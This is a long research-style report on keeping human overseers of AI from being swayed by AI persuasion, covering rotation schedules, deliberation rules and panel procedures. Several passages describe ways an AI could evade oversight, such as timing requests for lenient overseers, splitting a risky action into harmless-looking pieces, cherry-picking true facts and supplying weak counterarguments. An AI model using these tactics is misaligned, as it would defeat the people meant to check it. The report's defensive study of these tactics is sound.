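Suppose each week on duty adds one unit of AI influence to an overseer, and a tenth of the accumulated influence fades every week, on duty or off. An overseer with S units then has 0.9S + 1 after another week on duty, or 0.9S after a week off. An overseer who is always on duty approaches 10 units, where each week's gain equals what fades, and reaches 9 units after 22 weeks.

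Now suppose two people share the job and swap every n weeks. Once the pattern settles, each carries

10 / (1 + 0.9ⁿ)

units at the end of a stint, and 10 minus that amount at the end of a rest.

| Schedule | End of a stint | End of a rest | Average over all weeks | Average while on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent duty | 10 | no rest | 10 | 10 |
| 26 weeks on, 26 off | 9.4 | 0.6 | 5 | 7.0 |
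| 13 weeks on, 13 off | 8.0 | 2.0 | 5 | 5.9 |
| 4 weeks on, 4 off | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5 | 5.3 |
| 1 week on, 1 off | 5.3 | 4.7 | 5 | 5.3 |

In this model, rotation spreads the influence among overseers without reducing the total, because every week of duty adds one unit to somebody. Two people who average 5 units have the same total as one person at 10.

The work that resting overseers do matters a good deal. If it is unrelated, the AI gets verdicts only from the person on duty, and with four-week swaps the influence behind those verdicts falls from 10 units to 5.3. If they supervise another AI that uses similar arguments, they are still exposed to the same kind of influence. If all the overseers help write the laboratory's rules on acceptable risk, rotation only replaces one heavily influenced author with two moderately influenced ones.

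Rotation can also help if influence is harmless below some threshold. Suppose verdicts change only above 7 units of influence. A permanent overseer passes that level in week 12, while a pair who swap every four weeks never reach it. But if the threshold is 3 units, the same schedule keeps both people above it all the time, whereas permanent duty would affect only one. Nobody knows whether overseers have such a threshold or where it lies.

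A laboratory could instead reserve its most dangerous decisions for its freshest overseers. This favours long stints and long rests, since overseers carry 0.6 units when they return after 26 weeks away, but 4 units after only four weeks.

Resting overseers also make a poor holdout group. With four-week swaps, someone finishing a stint carries only about 2 units more than someone finishing a rest. If 10 units raise an overseer's approval rate by 8 points, as in the earlier holdout example, 2 units raise it by less than 2 points. With 30 people in each group, the standard error would be about 3 points, which is larger than the difference being measured.

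### How quickly persuasion fades

The figure of a tenth a week is an assumption, but several experiments allow a rough check. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats in the United States spent five minutes with a chatbot that discussed either cats and dogs or how Republicans think about environmental policy. The conversations about Republicans made people warmer towards them, and 924 of the participants rated their feelings again a week later.

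Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had a chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower college fees. Support for this and related policies rose by 0.363 points on a five-point scale and was still up by 0.206 points five weeks later. A video of a human advocate had nearly the same effect both times.

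In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again contacted participants from the comparison with debaters and canvassers, and 2,782 rated the political statements again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. The table includes an earlier follow-up of conversations with GPT-4o, from the study that compared 19 models.

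| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the AI's effect that remained | Share remaining if a tenth fades each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | 1 week | 21% | 90% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 19-model study | 1 month | 36–42% | 63% |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 weeks | 57% | 59% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, comparison with human persuaders | about 10 months | 14% | 1% |

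These experiments used different models and measured different opinions, so their results do not form a single curve. Still, it looks as if most of the effect often fades faster than the model assumes and a small part lasts much longer. The ten-month figure is uncertain because the confidence interval for the remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points and the follow-up was not preregistered.

If some influence never fades, rotation can slow its build-up but rest can't remove it. Suppose 14 per cent of each week's influence is permanent. An overseer on permanent duty would gain 7.3 units of lasting influence in a year. One who works four weeks on and four off would take two years to reach the same level. The laboratory would then need to limit each person's total time as an overseer, as well as the length of each stint.

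Some effects of talking with an AI have shown no fading over two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that a reflective conversation with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and that the effect was just as large 14 days later. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot's effect on moral judgments appeared to grow slightly over two weeks, with its lead over a neutral conversation on a persuasion index rising from 0.107 to 0.128. The chatbot's own index rose more, from 0.087 to 0.158, but the index also rose after the neutral conversation, and the experiment had only about 50 participants. These results matter for overseers because drift in their standards may have more in common with changes in moral judgments and habits of thought than with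 changes in opinions about college fees.

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) gives some evidence on professionals, in this case doctors whom the AI reached only through their patients. Patients could consult a chatbot until their visit to the doctor ended. The doctors did not change how they practised in any lasting way. But three to six months later, there was still an effect on which diagnostic tests the patients received, possibly because some had gone on to consult other AI tools.

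### Whether repeated exposure adds up

The model also assumes that an AI influences an overseer as much in the twentieth week as in the first. But an AI's influence seems to weaken with repetition, at least within a single session. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran a ten-question quiz in which a persuader tried to steer each participant towards a right or wrong answer. On the first question, participants followed the AI about 13 percentage points more often than they followed paid human persuaders. The AI's lead shrank by about one point with each question, while the humans stayed equally persuasive. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that people changed their stance less often as a conversation with an AI went on.

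If each further week influences an overseer less than the last, rotation increases the total influence. The table compares one permanent overseer with two who swap every four weeks, under three assumptions about how much influence each week adds.

| Weekly gain | Permanent overseer (units) | Two overseers sharing the job, added together (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 unit | 10 | 10 |
| 1 unit, less 0.1 for each unit already accumulated | 5 | 6.7 |
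| 1 unit, plus 0.05 for each unit already accumulated | 20 | 13.1 |

In the second row, two people sharing the job are influenced a third more in total than one person would be, because the laboratory keeps exposing people at the stage when they are easiest to persuade. In the third row, familiarity makes the next argument more convincing, so sharing the job lowers the total influence by about a third.

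No experiment has yet settled which row is closest to the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues ask for tests of whether repeated conversations sustain or compound an AI's effect. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data of roughly this kind. Each of 770 Italian adults talked to the same AI about the same topic once a week for four weeks and reported after each session how much their opinion had changed. But the study had no comparison group that skipped the conversations, and the researchers asked the AI to point out fallacies instead of arguing for a set position. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions, and those who stayed may differ from those who left.

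### Bank supervisors who take turns

Evidence on what a new overseer contributes comes from fields where the law replaces inspectors on a schedule. Under the Riegle Act of 1994 and later rules, state and federal supervisors alternate in examining many state-chartered US banks every 12 or 18 months, and rate the bank's soundness each time. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared state and federal ratings of the same bank. Because the schedule does not depend on a bank's condition, neither kind of supervisor should systematically examine weaker banks. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the sample covered banks with assets below $10 billion from 1996 to 2010.

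Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest in ratings of bank management, where supervisors have the most discretion. States whose supervisors were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures, which suggests the federal supervisors were seeing real problems.

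The two groups of supervisors work for different bodies, though, and Agarwal and colleagues trace the leniency to concern for the local economy and to smaller budgets and staff. Their results show that rotating supervisors on a fixed schedule reveals differences that one permanent supervisor would have hidden, but not that a newcomer judges better than someone who has grown used to a bank.

A laboratory could use its own handovers in the same way, comparing the departing overseer's approval rate with the newcomer's on the same kind of proposals. It could learn little from one handover. If approval rates vary between people with a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between two randomly chosen people has a standard deviation of 17 points. With 60 independent handovers, the standard error of the average difference falls to about 2.2 points.

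Before the rules changed, federal and state supervisors both oversaw each bank in every period. Agarwal and colleagues also found that oversight became significantly more lenient when the supervisors began to alternate. A laboratory that wants a newcomer to catch more should therefore have the newcomer and the experienced overseer both judge the riskiest proposals, instead of taking turns.

Banks also improved their figures somewhat as a federal examination approached. An AI agent that could work out who was on duty might similarly save its riskiest requests for the more lenient overseer. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what an overseer will not inspect could time its actions accordingly. The laboratory could make this harder by assigning proposals at random and preventing the AI from accessing the duty roster.

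### Changing the auditor

An accounting firm audits a company's accounts every year, usually under the direction of one partner. According to *Auditor tenure and rotation* (Lennox, 2014), US law has required the lead partner and the reviewing partner to rotate at least every five years since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Supporters of rotation expect a newcomer to take a fresh look at the accounts, while opponents expect the newcomer to know too little about the client.

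In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang used Chinese records of audit adjustments, the corrections that follow from an audit. They found significantly more adjustments in the new partner's first year, as one would expect when someone new examines the accounts, but also in the departing partner's last year. In a magazine article from an accountancy body (ACCA, 2018), Zhang says that the approaching handover gives the departing partner a stronger incentive to do good work. Rotation might therefore improve an overseer's judgment before the replacement arrives, provided that the overseer knows someone will soon review their recent approvals.

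American data are less favourable to rotation. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) describes a study of 3,300 clients of the six largest US audit firms, with 2,385 compulsory changes of partner between 2008 and 2014. On average, audit quality was unrelated to how long the partner had served. In the first two years after a change, however, companies announced more corrections to accounts they had already published. New partners may have been finding their predecessors' errors, though inexperience could also have caused some of the errors.

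Changing the whole audit firm is a stronger remedy than changing the partner, because a new partner from the same firm inherits its files and habits. CPA Practice Advisor (2018) reports that Zvi Singer and Jing Zhang doubt that changing the partner is an adequate substitute. The European Union requires companies to invite bids from other auditors after ten years. According to Lennox, a US government study concluded in 2003 that requiring companies to change firms might not be the most efficient approach.

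Some audit rules let a partner return to a client after a cooling-off period. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* found that returning partners tended to treat their former clients more favourably, judging by how often they qualified their opinion of the accounts. Clients were also more likely to get their old partner back if their auditors had demanded larger adjustments just before the cooling-off period ended. A laboratory should be wary if the team that wants its proposals approved has any say in which overseers return.

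### Rotation advice and rules for AI

Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving overseers between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, to prevent fatigue and the habit of deferring to the AI. They also recommend shifts for high-stakes or long-running work, so that no single person has to stay alert throughout. Unlike rest, alternating with unassisted work lets overseers practise the skills they need to check the AI. Mitchell and colleagues did not test these measures on overseers.

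They also suggest that missing planted errors could trigger a break, rotation or retraining for an overseer. Such a trigger needs more than a handful of planted errors. Suppose an alert overseer misses one in ten on average, a tired one misses three in ten, and the laboratory plants ten errors and rotates anyone who misses three or more. The rule would catch the tired overseer 62 per cent of the time and wrongly remove the alert one 7 per cent of the time.

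Regulators in other fields set fixed time limits for overseers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and normally limits each one to seven years at the same plant. The EU's Digital Services Act bars an audit organisation from auditing the same large online platform for more than ten consecutive years. The EU's AI Act requires the outside bodies that assess high-risk AI systems to be independent of the developer, but it sets no such time limit for them or for the people who supervise a system in use.

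### Where rotation falls short

New overseers know less than the people they replace, and the gap can last. Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, found signs of difficulty in the first year after a change of partner at the four largest audit firms, and for at least three years at other firms. If an overseer needs three months to become competent and serves for one year, a quarter of the overseers are learning at any time. A laboratory that rotated its staff this quickly might lose more to inexperience than it gained by reducing drift.

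The departing overseer is often the obvious person to train the newcomer, but may pass on the standards that rotation was meant to replace. In the exposure model, if each overseer serves 26 weeks and the newcomer absorbs half of the predecessor's accumulated influence, newcomers start with 4.8 units, about as much as they would get from six weeks on duty. The laboratory could instead have newcomers learn from written rules and old cases, and record their verdicts on a set of current proposals before they meet their predecessors.

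Rotation replaces the overseers but not the AI. If developers train the AI on each overseer's verdicts, it may become better at persuading the next one. If its justifications improved so much that a week on duty added two units instead of one, two people who swapped every four weeks would each average 10 units, as much as a permanent overseer did before. The AI can also cite past approvals, and a newcomer may hesitate to refuse a request that three predecessors granted. A laboratory could withhold those approvals from newcomers for their first few weeks, but the newcomers would then also miss the good reasons for some of them.

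Rotation also does nothing about common drift, because a newcomer from the same pool will have drifted too.

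## Deliberation rules that limit persuasion by AI

Rotation changes which overseer reads the AI's justifications, but someone still reads them. Deliberation rules try to make the justifications less likely to sway that person. This section covers rules for an overseer working alone, because discussion among overseers brings its own problems.

### Recording a judgment first

People who see a recommendation before thinking about a case tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants estimated a quantity and saw a misleading number either before or after the background information. On average, those who saw it afterwards got 68 per cent of the way from that number to the true value, and those who saw it first got 51 per cent. The reported effect size (0.52 standard deviations) is smaller than these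 averages imply, so the exact benefit of showing the number later is uncertain.

Overseers who record their own verdict first will still move toward the AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathologists who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. On average they moved about halfway to the AI's figure, so someone who first said 40 per cent and then saw the AI's 60 would settle near 50. Moving halfway is best if the pathologist and the AI are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, so the result does not show that the pathologists relied on the AI too much.

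Overseers should also record how sure they are. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 answers on which 27 people had initially disagreed with an AI. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42 per cent. Confident people will also resist switching when they are wrong.

The record also lets a laboratory measure over-reliance, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines as abandoning a correct first answer for wrong AI advice. Reliance can be measured only on cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. If an overseer is right on 80 per cent of approve-or-refuse cases and the AI on 90 per cent, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 26 cases in 100. Over-reliance can appear only in the eight of those where the overseer is right.

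### Shorter exchanges

Capping how much an AI can write limits how many claims it can make. A laboratory might allow 200 words of justification and two follow-up questions. The best evidence for such a cap comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' study, in which the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it was held to human length and speed. But the debaters were persuasive too, so a cap at that level would still leave the AI a good deal of influence.

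Even very short conversations with an AI can be persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with an AI. In the first of four experiments, the conversations averaged 1.2 minutes and six messages. On questions where the students had been unsure, their confidence moved 33 points out of 100 towards the AI's answer. A bare statement of which answer the AI favoured was much less persuasive, but an overseer could learn very little from it.

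Style may matter as much as length. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) expands on the ten-question quiz experiment described in the section on rotation. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 70 words per chat, against 14 for human persuaders. Of five text features analyzed together, only the use of extreme words such as "completely" and "totally" explained a significant part of Claude's advantage. Banning such words would be easy, but they may only accompany whatever makes the text persuasive. The Chinese model DeepSeek v3 used them more often than Claude and was less persuasive.

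### Hearing the opposite case

If overseers read only the AI's argument for its own answer, they may look for reasons to agree with it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing both sides would help. In the study, 192 people each answered four difficult two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, Lojban. An older OpenAI model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

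Participants first recorded a probability for each answer. Half then read the model's arguments for both answers, and all of them questioned the model freely before giving a final probability. Telling half the participants about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before using the model | 55% |
| Participants after using it, without both arguments | 69% |
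| Participants after using it, with both arguments | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

The two groups did not differ significantly in how much their accuracy improved. But those who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer, multiplying the odds they gave it by about 2.9, compared with 5.0 in the other group. They were also more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. Their final probabilities were worse on average, probably because the model was right three times in four, so trusting it usually helped. A laboratory might accept worse probabilities on average if approving a dangerous proposal does far more harm than refusing a safe one.

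The same experiment shows how a strict cap on questions could keep people from catching a model's errors. In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had found contradictions in what the model said or pieced the answer together by questioning it in different ways. Looking for contradictions would not have worked against a model that misled them consistently.

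### Checking claims

Requiring the AI to write down claims specific enough to look up helps only if overseers can check those claims well. Recchia and colleagues' second experiment gave people much better conditions for checking claims. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on similar subjects. For each question, participants recorded a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75 per cent of the time, and recorded a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

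Participants who received the list did no better, answering 73 per cent of questions correctly against 74 per cent for the others. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse (72 against 74 per cent). Among the remaining 39, who could earn $15 for each correct answer, the difference was not significant. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggested questions would help a non-expert.

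In both groups, the online research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They suggest that participants may have become more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. For example, someone who confirms that a server is encrypted may feel surer that copying data to it is safe, even if the wrong person has the key.

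Ten other people researched the same questions without any AI and got 73 per cent right. Two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment, with about 90 and 88 per cent, while two others scored 50 and 58. The group is too small to show that avoiding the AI's answer helps, but its results suggest that checkers who never see that answer might lose little accuracy.

### Waiting, and keeping questioners apart from deciders

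A waiting period gives persuasion time to fade and contrary evidence time to arrive. The experiments described earlier do not show how long a laboratory should wait, because between 21 and 57 per cent of an AI's effect remained after one to five weeks, with no consistent pattern. There is more direct evidence about haste. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* relied more on the AI under time pressure, and *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites earlier research that found stronger anchoring when people had little time. But Recchia's participants had 20 minutes and still became more confident in wrong answers. Overseers might do better to spend the wait away from the AI's argument, or reading someone else's objections to it. Nobody appears to have tested a waiting rule on people who supervise AI.

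A stricter rule would have one team question the AI and write up the facts and their sources, and a second team decide from that document without knowing what the AI recommended. This would address what Recchia and colleagues call an implicit consultancy effect, in which a judge who knows or can guess what the AI claims may be biased before any safeguard begins. All of their participants saw the AI's answer, so the study gives a reason to try separation but did not test it.

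Deciders could often guess the recommendation, since an AI that asks to copy a dataset evidently favours copying it. A laboratory could mix the AI's requests with requests from people in the same format, so that deciders do not know which came from the AI. The questioners would still be exposed to the AI and might pass on its view through the facts they choose to include.

### Whether truth has an advantage

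These rules do the most good if, under them, honest arguments are more persuasive than dishonest ones. Researchers can check this with a two-sided test. They take questions with known answers, randomly assign the AI to argue for the true or the false answer, and compare how far it moves judges in each case. Without random assignment, the AI would usually choose the true answer, and a judge who simply agreed with it would look discerning. If the AI argues for the false answer half the time, such a judge scores only 50 per cent.

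If A₀ is judges' accuracy without the AI, Aₜ their accuracy when it argues for the truth, and A_f their accuracy when it argues for the falsehood, then

truth advantage = (Aₜ − A₀) − (A₀ − A_f).

In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people working alone got 70.2 per cent of answers right. Claude raised this to 82.4 per cent when it argued for the right answer and lowered it to 55.1 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. Its truth advantage, the gain minus the loss, was therefore −2.9 points. But people who start at 70 per cent have more room to fall than to rise. Measured in odds, Claude's honest arguments doubled the odds of a right answer and its dishonest ones nearly halved them, so the two were about equally persuasive. DeepSeek was more persuasive when it argued for the wrong answer by either measure, raising accuracy by 8.3 points and lowering it by 17.5.

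In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked each of 2,724 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate its truth from 0 to 100. They then randomly assigned OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue for or against it. They first used a version with its safety training removed, then the standard version, then the standard version with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table compares these results with those of the other experiments, and counts arguments against a conspiracy theory as arguments for the truth.

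| Experiment | Measure | AI argued for truth | AI argued for falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Claude | Change in accuracy (points) | +12.2 | −15.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek | Change in accuracy (points) | +8.3 | −17.5 |
| Jones and colleagues, first experiment | Share who adopted the AI's answer | 76% | 82% |
| Costello and colleagues, no safety training | Shift in belief (points) | 12.1 | 13.7 |
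| Costello and colleagues, standard model | Shift in belief (points) | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| Costello and colleagues, told to be truthful | Shift in belief (points) | 11.2 | 4.8 |

Truth had a clear advantage only in the last row. Arguments against a conspiracy theory more often produced very large changes, moving 16 per cent of people by at least 40 points, compared with 8 per cent for arguments in favour. But people rated the arguments in favour as stronger and trusted AI more after hearing them. Overseers' satisfaction with a justification is therefore a poor guide to its honesty.

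The truthfulness instruction worked partly because the model did not always promote the theory it was assigned. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it brought in accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, but the published averages imply that it still rose by about 8 points in the rest. An AI that meant to mislead its overseers would not change sides or obey an instruction to be truthful, so a laboratory would have to enforce the rule by checking the AI's claims.

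Judges can learn to discount a bad adviser, but they seem to need outside feedback. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, 123 students had four conversations with an AI and learned the right answer after each one. In a fifth conversation, 95 per cent adopted the AI's answer if it had always been right, compared with 61 per cent if it had always been wrong. But across the four experiments, people who got no feedback followed a consistently wrong AI 48 per cent of the time and a consistently right one 38 per cent.

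As the quiz went on, Liu's participants became less likely to follow Claude's false advice, by 1.6 points per question, but not significantly less likely to follow its true advice. They had started at 70 per cent accuracy, whereas Jones's students did no better than guessing, so they were probably better placed to notice when the AI was wrong. Jones and colleagues likewise found an advantage for truth only when people were already very confident of their answer. It seems unwise to rely on true advice being more persuasive than false advice when overseers cannot judge a proposal alone, which is when they most need help.

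### Protecting deliberation from competition

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested a similar protection for society as a whole, which would shield deliberation from competition. By deliberation he meant people working out what they want, learning, talking and resolving disagreements. By competition he meant things like making money, campaigning and fighting wars. Because competition rewards whatever wins, it can push people towards ideas that spread easily and towards whichever AI is available first, whether or not they would endorse either on reflection.

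Two rivals could stop competing until they had finished deliberating, but they would have to halt even economic growth that might give one an edge. Christiano preferred to separate competition from deliberation. Aligned AI systems would earn money and keep each side safe while the people deliberated at their own pace, then use the gains as those people directed. Misaligned AI would work against this separation, because the quickest way to compete would be to empower systems with goals of their own.

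Christiano admitted that persuasion does not fit either category. People need to hear good arguments from others who believe them, but the same conversations let each side mislead the other, and each has a reason to become smarter faster so that it can manipulate the other. He suggested that the two sides could deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time, or agree early to rules against manipulation. Sides that separated might find it hard to come back together, since either could have turned hostile in the meantime, and they might have to share detailed records of their history to regain trust. He expected this to be messy and had no clean solution.

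He also worried that isolation removes a useful check on bad reasoning. A community that reasons badly normally loses out to others, but if AI systems protect its resources, it can reach absurd conclusions and still have the means to act on them. Christiano still favoured the separation on balance, and wondered whether people could keep some safe forms of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live.

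If a laboratory isolated the panel that decides its risk standards, to protect it from the AI's arguments and from release deadlines, the panel would also be cut off from people who could point out its mistakes. One remedy is to have panel members predict how often approved proposals will cause trouble, then show them the results.

### Barnes's proposals

The alignment researcher Beth Barnes listed four ways to limit persuasive AI in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She doubted that people could keep persuasive systems rare, because so many want to build powerful AI. She also did not expect critical-thinking techniques, or ways to verify that one is talking to a human, to keep pace with persuasive AI. She had more hope for identifying manipulative systems, so that society could ban or label them, and for AI filters that help people screen what they read. She thought people had to come to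 trust truthful filters before persuasive systems became common, because whoever controlled those systems could otherwise corrupt the checks.

Barnes argued that persuasion is easier to train than correct explanation, because developers can reward persuasion by asking people whether an argument convinced them, but need experts to check whether an explanation is correct. She therefore advised laboratories not to train on naive customer feedback, and to measure and eventually certify truthfulness. A reader replied that this gap is widest in philosophy, where nobody has a good account of what makes an explanation correct. Many disputes about acceptable risk are partly philosophical, so certification could not settle them.

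Later experiments have tested parts of this list. Costello's results support her emphasis on truthfulness, but only for a model that follows instructions. They also show that GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards did little. Labelling manipulation looks harder, since Akbulut and colleagues found that a model persuaded people about equally well with and without instructions to use manipulative cues. Her doubts about critical thinking look justified. Jones and colleagues told their students to think critically because the adviser might be wrong, but 79 per cent still adopted its answer in the final conversation.

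Barnes also proposed software that would remove the charisma from a text but keep its ideas. A laboratory could try this on justifications, for instance by reducing each to a list of claims with sources. Liu's finding about extreme words is some reason to expect this to help.

### What rules on input cannot stop

An AI can mislead people by choosing which true facts to show them. Suppose 20 true facts favour a proposal and 20 count against it, and each multiplies or divides the odds that the proposal is safe by 1.2. An overseer who started at even odds and weighed all 40 would stay there. One who saw only ten favourable facts, and took them as a fair sample, would put the probability that the proposal is safe at 86 per cent. A cap of five claims would lower that to 71 per cent, but a fact-checker would find no error in either case. Costello and colleagues found signs that accurate claims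 can mislead in this way, as the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief in the conspiracy by 8 to 13 points, depending on the version of the experiment.

A rule that overseers must hear the opposite case helps less if the same AI supplies it. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a politician who asks an AI for evidence against its own claim and gets the weakest counterarguments available. A colleague's remark, a think-tank report and letters from voters all seem to confirm the claim, but they trace back to the same AI. The essay suggests using rival AIs to expose each other's lies, and avoiding large shared memories that would let copies of one AI coordinate. It also cautions that rivals may not always be willing or able to expose each other. The scenario is pessimistic because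 it assumes the AI is trying hard to deceive, and the essay offers arguments rather than measurements.

Rules on input also leave the AI some control over the agenda. It may decide which proposals to make, when to make them and how to divide them up. If it asks to copy a dataset in ten pieces, an overseer could follow every rule and approve ten requests that each look harmless. Recording a verdict first offers little protection when the AI wrote the description of the case.

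An AI's good record can make later deception easier. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, 24 students whose AI had been right four times then heard it argue for a false answer, and 96 per cent adopted it. Overseers who have found an AI reliable for a year have far more reason to trust it than those students did.

Change can also build up over many sessions that each look safe. Suppose that under the rules, each session still shifts an overseer's approval rate by a tenth of a point. Five sessions a week add half a point, and if a tenth of the accumulated shift fades each week, as in the earlier exposure model, the total levels off at 5 points. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 12 points, researchers would need about 226,000 people in each of two groups to detect the effect of one session 80 per cent of the time. A comparison over many months has a better chance, but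 with 60 working overseers and 20 holdouts, it would detect a 5-point effect only about 36 per cent of the time.

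## Group procedures against conformity and polarisation

A laboratory could send its riskiest proposals to a panel of overseers, since several people know more than one and can catch each other's mistakes. But a panel can also fail in ways a lone overseer cannot, even if no member has read anything persuasive by an AI. Much of the research on group decisions concerns these failures, and researchers have designed several procedures to prevent them.

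### Groupthink

In 1971 the psychologist Irving Janis proposed that close-knit groups under stress begin to care more about agreeing than about being right. He called this groupthink. Members keep doubts to themselves, press dissenters to conform and shield the group from unwelcome news, so the group considers few options and makes no plan for failure. Janis based the theory on American policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which he contrasted with two decisions that turned out well.

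Groupthink theory became famous without much testing. *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies. Rose judged in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (2011) that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables.

Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed 11 laboratory studies and found little support for Janis's claim that close-knit groups are most at risk of groupthink. In three of the studies, members of close-knit groups censored themselves less than members of other groups. The evidence that leaders affect discussion was stronger. When a leader pushed a favoured solution, the group usually mentioned fewer facts and considered fewer options. There was also some evidence that poor procedures lead to poor decisions. In one experiment, groups that had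 to be unanimous made worse decisions than groups that followed the majority.

Aldag (2022) is harsher in *Groupthink*, citing an experiment from 2000 that tested 23 of the theory's predictions. It confirmed two, and seven of the other relationships were significant in the opposite direction. Aldag also objects that people often apply the term "groupthink" to any process that led to a bad outcome, which makes the theory impossible to refute. Janis meant the theory only for highly stressful decisions, so it might not apply to a panel that reviews routine software changes.

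A laboratory can still use the better-supported parts. The chair should give an opinion last, and each overseer could sign a verdict that they may later have to defend. In one experiment that Esser describes, groups whose members had to answer for their decision argued more and took fewer risks. A follow-up found similar effects in groups of men but not in groups of women.

### Like-minded panels

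Discussion can also make people more extreme. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, recruited 63 people from mainly liberal Boulder and mainly conservative Colorado Springs, Colorado. They discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups with others from their own city. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative. The groups also became more uniform.

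According to *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), the shift appeared even in opinions people gave anonymously, so some of them had probably changed their minds instead of just going along with the group in public. One explanation is that most arguments in a like-minded group favour the same side, so each member hears new reasons for a view they already held. Another is that people want to appear at least as committed as those around them.

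The questions were political, and the researchers deliberately grouped like-minded people together. Laboratory overseers may disagree more. But if a panel's members have all come to trust the same AI, a discussion could make them more permissive than any of them was before. The laboratory could reduce this risk by picking members whose first verdicts on old cases lean different ways.

### Facts that only one member knows

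A panel also fails if nobody mentions the decisive fact. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, tasks in which each member has only some of the information and the best option looks inferior until the members pool it. *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010) used a choice between three candidates for a professorship. The table shows the points for and against each.

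| Candidate | All the information | What a misled member saw |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 3 bad |
| B | 5 good, 3 bad | 5 good, 1 bad |
| C | 5 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 1 bad |

A is the best candidate, but these members saw all of A's faults and only half of A's merits. When the researchers gave this partial information to other students, 76 per cent chose B and 10 per cent chose A. In such experiments, groups usually choose the option their shared information favours. In 2012 Li Lu and colleagues combined 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information.

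One reason is probability. Suppose each member of a five-person panel has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all five will come up 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), but a fact known to only one will come up 40 per cent. Members also tend to trust a fact more when someone else confirms it, and nobody else can confirm a fact that only one member knows.

Groups can still choose wrongly after sharing all their information, because people look harder for weaknesses in evidence against an option they already prefer. Faulmüller and colleagues gave individuals all the information, without discussion, and compared their choices with those of real groups. They estimated that almost half of groups would still choose wrongly for this reason alone. Requiring overseers to record their own verdicts first might strengthen this effect by committing them to a view, so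 they should also list the facts behind their verdicts.

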